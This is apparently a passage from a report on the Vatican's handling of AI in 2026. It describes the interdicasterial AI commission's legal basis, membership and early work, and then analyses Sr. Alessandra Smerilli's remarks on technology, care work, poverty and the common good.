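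Other speakers paid more attention to the people AI might harm. Rowlands (2026) said people should see themselves as more than "market agents" and that the most vulnerable must "be heard first". Lushombo spoke about protecting vulnerable workers, but also thought the Church and society in the global South could use AI to give people a voice. Olah said people inside the industry need outside critics willing to say hard things. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) remarked that it was odd for Leo to criticise AI companies while hosting one of them.

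To help people study the text, the dicastery then gathered resources on its *Magnifica Humanitas* page, and Laudato Si' Action Platform's *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) republished its short summary. The Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* links to the dicastery's kit of pastoral materials for people who want to read the encyclical in depth. The office had done similar work for the 2024 peace message.

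There is no comparable evidence that the dicastery helped to write the encyclical. Leo XIV said that the text grew out of listening to scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers, but he did not name any drafters. According to Jacobin, he dropped the broad consultation that Francis had introduced. The dicastery may still have contributed, but nobody can yet attribute any paragraph to Czerny or Smerilli.

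### How the AI commission works

The dicastery's role in the AI commission is much better documented. Leo approved the commission at an audience with Czerny on 3 May 2026. Czerny recorded the decision in a rescript, a written record of what the pope has granted, dated 12 May. The Vatican published it on 16 May as *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026). The commission's legal basis is Article 28 of *Praedicate Evangelium*. *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI* (de Carvalho, 2026) explains that Article 28 lets the head of a dicastery set up a commission on matters that concern several departments and need "frequent mutual consultation".

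Seven institutions each appoint one representative to the commission. Four are departments of the Curia: the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development and the dicasteries for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication. The other three are the pontifical academies for life, for the sciences and for the social sciences. The Academy for Life launched the Rome Call, and the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education wrote *Antiqua et Nova*. Three more bodies attend as observers, according to the development dicastery: the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy, which oversees Vatican finances, and the Governorate, which administers Vatican City. The commission may well need these observers most if it wants to change how the Vatican buys and uses software.

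Under the rescript, the coordinating institution must help members work together and exchange information about their AI projects, including "policies on its use within the Holy See". This wording lets members discuss such policies but gives the commission no authority to impose them. The commission cannot overrule a member or change its own membership without the pope's approval, and it has no authority over companies or governments. The dicastery's notice adds broader aims, such as supporting local churches, keeping in touch with experts and watching for the dangers Leo describes, but no means of enforcement.

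The dicastery coordinates the commission for the first year, and the pope can renew that term. After that, he will choose one of the seven institutions to coordinate it for a year at a time. Because the mandate belongs to the dicastery rather than to Czerny, it stayed there when he retired and Smerilli became prefect. She then entrusted the coordination to him. Czerny runs the commission and speaks for it, while Smerilli heads the institution responsible for its work. This keeps the person who started the commission in charge of it, but it also makes his statements poor evidence of her opinions.

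### What the commission has done

The members first met on 17 June 2026. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the dicastery's report, records that Czerny opened by drawing attention to the speed of AI's development and its effect on human dignity. He also mentioned the Church's growing dialogue with technology companies and the strong response to the encyclical. The members described their own projects and agreed that the commission should coordinate work on AI inside the Holy See and be a point of reference for people working on the subject elsewhere.

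The commission's possible next steps were mapping existing initiatives, collecting themes from its members, working on guidelines for the use of AI within the Holy See and creating a website. The members planned to meet again in mid-July, but by late November the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development had added no further report on the commission to its AI page.

Czerny has been more visible than the commission. In October he told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that AI needs stricter rules, according to Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. He compared AI to cars suddenly appearing in a world with no traffic rules. Cars developed slowly and the rules developed with them, he said, but AI is moving much faster. He found it remarkable that the heads of AI companies were among the first to warn about it, and could think of few precedents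 except perhaps some nuclear physicists. He was not confident that regulation would succeed, given the decay of security agreements and the world's failure to deal effectively with climate change.

El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026) reports that he made a different argument on 19 November, at a European forum on AI. He said leaders should exercise authority "from below", staying close enough to communities to understand what is changing in their work and schools. This applies the principle of subsidiarity, and it complements his call for stricter rules, since regulators who have never met the people affected may write bad ones. Four days later he spoke at the Pontifical Lateran University on new forms of slavery in the age of AI. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age* notes that he wanted young people to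 learn a love of truth, intellectual humility and a desire for peace.

Czerny gave his fullest public account of the commission in an interview with Rome Reports on 6 December. "We are just starting," he said, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026), which still calls him prefect. The members meet about once a month. They plan a website and want to contact dioceses in different countries to learn what each is already doing. Czerny also hopes to propose guidelines to the Holy See and to local churches, so that administrators, priests and parishioners use AI well. In June the members had discussed guidelines only for the Holy See. The guidelines were still in preparation in December, and an office would be free to ignore them unless the pope or its own head made them binding.

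## What Smerilli has said about AI, work, poverty and peace

Czerny has discussed AI in several speeches and interviews. Smerilli appears to have said little about it publicly, and her talks on business, care and exclusion are a better guide to how she thinks. For most of these talks, the dicastery published a short summary with a few quotations, so the wording is often the dicastery's rather than hers.

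### Her remarks on AI

The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development lists two of Smerilli's trips on its AI page, though neither headline mentions AI. An item of 16 October 2026, headlined "The data arrived late. You were already there", covers her address to women religious (sisters and nuns) in Chicago. An item of 3 November covers a mission to Argentina. The Chicago headline would suit a talk about sisters who were helping a neighbourhood before any survey recorded its problems, or one about the limits of software that relies on data. It does not establish her view of AI, and the label on the page shows only how the dicastery classifies the trip.

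Her most direct known statement is still her remark in the video about the 2024 peace message that the Church has to take an interest in AI because technology affects people. Her argument has two premises. The first is that AI affects people's lives, which anyone can confirm by looking at software that screens job applicants. The second is that the Church must concern itself with whatever affects people, which is a moral and religious claim. A secular reader might reject that claim and still accept her conclusion, since Catholic schools and hospitals have to decide how to use AI in any case.

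By the same reasoning, the Church should take an interest in mortgage rates and antibiotics, so the argument doesn't show that AI deserves special attention or that the Church has anything useful to add. It also doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons should be banned, since someone who builds them could accept it as readily as someone who wants a ban.

The dicastery's accounts of her talks in Milan, Madrid, Bilbao and Rome in 2025 and 2026 do not mention AI, and neither does the full text of her 2025 speech in Cape Town. These talks were all about other subjects, and she may have spoken elsewhere about losing control of advanced systems, pausing their development or passing particular AI laws. These sources do not show whether she shares Leo's wish for slower adoption or Czerny's call for stricter rules.

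### Technology and profit

Smerilli made an argument similar to the popes' criticism of technology when she spoke to diocesan pastoral workers in Bilbao on 11 May 2026. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Sr. Smerilli’s Mission to Spain* (2026), she told them that environmental damage and human exclusion have a common root in an approach to development that puts profit first, "reduces life to mere technology" and disregards people's dignity.

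She presented this as the central observation of *Laudato si'*, Francis's encyclical on ecology. Leo XIV starts from the same observation in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He recalls Francis's criticism of the technocratic paradigm (92) and adds that AI, robotics and biotechnology have helped to spread it (93). Smerilli spoke four days before Leo signed the encyclical, but both were drawing on Francis, so the resemblance is not evidence that she worked on Leo's text. The dicastery does not report her making Leo's connection to AI.

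Part of this diagnosis is the moral claim that an economy ought to respect human dignity. Another part is the causal claim that a single model of development produces both pollution and exclusion, which researchers could test by comparing countries. The Soviet Union is an awkward case because its planners had no shareholders to satisfy, yet they diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton and ruined the fishing towns on its shores. A defender could fairly reply that the planners treated the sea as a technical resource and ignored the people who depended on it, so the rest of the diagnosis still fits. But that reply implies that public ownership of AI companies would not be enough to solve the problem.

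That afternoon she told students at the University of Deusto and a group of Catholic entrepreneurs that the economy needs a "true economic conversion". She said this concerns structures and systems, but "first and foremost consciences". The emphasis differs from Francis's 2024 peace message, which called for a binding treaty. The audience may explain some of the difference, because business owners can change how they treat their staff but cannot pass laws. Smerilli also said that humanity's future depends partly on institutional decisions, so her remarks do not rule out regulation.

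Conscience is a weak safeguard, though, when competitors do not share it. A manager who refuses to buy software that tracks every keystroke may lose a contract to one who buys it. If the software cuts costs, the firm that refuses it needs either customers who care about the monitoring or a rule that also binds its competitors.

### Work and care

Smerilli made her most distinctive remarks on work in a discussion of health care at a forum in Milan in March 2025, organised by Bocconi University and the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Sr. Alessandra Smerilli at ‘Pact4Future’* (2025) summarises her argument that work is a form of participation, which people need in order to feel recognised. She said the same is true of caring for others, but that society has made much less progress in valuing care, and caring jobs often pay less well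 than they used to. She concluded that care will not be properly valued unless people rethink what work is and how much time it takes up.

The first step, on participation and recognition, is close to the Church's long-standing teaching that work matters because of its effect on the worker. The points about pay and working time are more typical of an economist. The claim about pay can be checked, but the summary gives no country, period or figures, and does not make clear whether care pays less in absolute terms or only compared with other jobs.

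In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol explained why care becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. A nurse needs about as long to wash a patient as a nurse did fifty years ago, while a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. As factory wages rise, hospitals have to raise theirs or lose staff. Governments and families who pay for care then have a motive to hold care workers' wages down. If AI makes office work much cheaper and leaves bedside care largely as it is, that pressure will grow.

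AI could also free the time that Smerilli wants for care. If new software cuts the work of four clerks on 40-hour weeks from 160 hours to 120, their firm can dismiss one of them or keep all four on 30 hours each. The shorter week fits Smerilli's view of work as participation better, because all four keep their jobs and each gains ten hours a week that could go to a child or an elderly parent. Keeping weekly pay the same would save the firm nothing on wages, while keeping hourly pay the same would cut each clerk's income by a quarter. In her remarks in Milan, Smerilli did not settle how to divide that cost.

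They do suggest a reason to doubt that a cash payment could fully make up for a lost job. A dismissed clerk on a generous benefit would still have lost the recognition that comes with work. The clerk might get some of that recognition from caring for relatives instead, if other people valued care as highly as Smerilli thinks they should.

### Poverty and exclusion

On 25 June 2026, five days before the announcement that she would become prefect, Smerilli received an honorary master's degree from the Luiss School of Government in Rome. Her lecture was called "Creating the possible". The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Sor Alessandra Smerilli recibe Maestría honoris causa* (2026) quotes her definition of governing as steering a society towards a desirable future. She said governments do this by finding room for human development that does not exist yet and by removing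 what holds back growth and the capacity to innovate.

This is friendlier to innovation than much of what the Vatican publishes on AI. By "obstacles" she probably meant poverty, since she was drawing on a mission to India and on places where conditions make progress difficult, though a technology company might take the word to mean regulation.

She added that people with the power to decide should not create the future by themselves. She credited this idea to Francis, who used to say that discarded people should be protagonists in building the future as well as recipients of public policy. A welfare office that applied this principle to AI would need to do more than make sure its software was fair. Before buying the software, it would let claimants help decide what the software measures and when a case must go to a human being. Francis had made a similar request in the peace message.

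In *Session on Sustainability*, her August 2025 speech to the G20 Interfaith Forum in Cape Town, Smerilli (2025) objected to treating migrants as problems rather than as members of the human family. She was speaking about climate and migration, but her objection would also apply to software that reduces an asylum seeker to a risk score. She would still have to say how officials with few staff should handle thousands of applications, since a slow and humane procedure can leave people waiting for years.

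Her concern for the poor closely follows both recent popes. Ecclesia, a Spanish Catholic magazine, quotes her as saying that charity towards the poor belongs to the heart of the Gospel and not to any one pontificate. She was discussing *Dilexi te*, Leo's exhortation on love for the poor, which she also cited in Bilbao. Spazio Spadoni's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli on ‘Making Space for Courage’*, a report of a conference talk, contains a more directly economic criticism, that the present system is inequitable and distorts living systems.

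### Peace and the common good

This record contains less from Smerilli on peace than on AI, work or poverty. In Cape Town, she asked her audience to welcome refugees and named conflict among the causes of forced migration, along with inequality and environmental damage. She also quoted the Letter to the Ephesians, in which Christ breaks down a dividing wall and makes peace between two peoples, but she took no position on weapons.

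Smerilli's background in economics gives her more to say about the common good. At a meeting of Christian business leaders in Madrid in May 2026, she called the economy a "living ecosystem of human relationships" and said that in a crisis one of our greatest strengths is "the power of acting together, rooted in shared values". These remarks seem to reflect her research on team reasoning, though the dicastery's account does not connect the two.

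That research bears on a problem she did not raise in Madrid. Suppose two AI developers can each win customers by skipping a month of safety tests, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both ran the tests than if neither did. Each will skip the tests if it reasons alone, but both will run them if they reason as a team. Rival companies, perhaps in different countries, have little reason to think of themselves as a team, whereas Smerilli's audience in Madrid already shared a faith and a professional association. Developers without such a bond would probably need an agreement that lets each verify that the other has run the tests.
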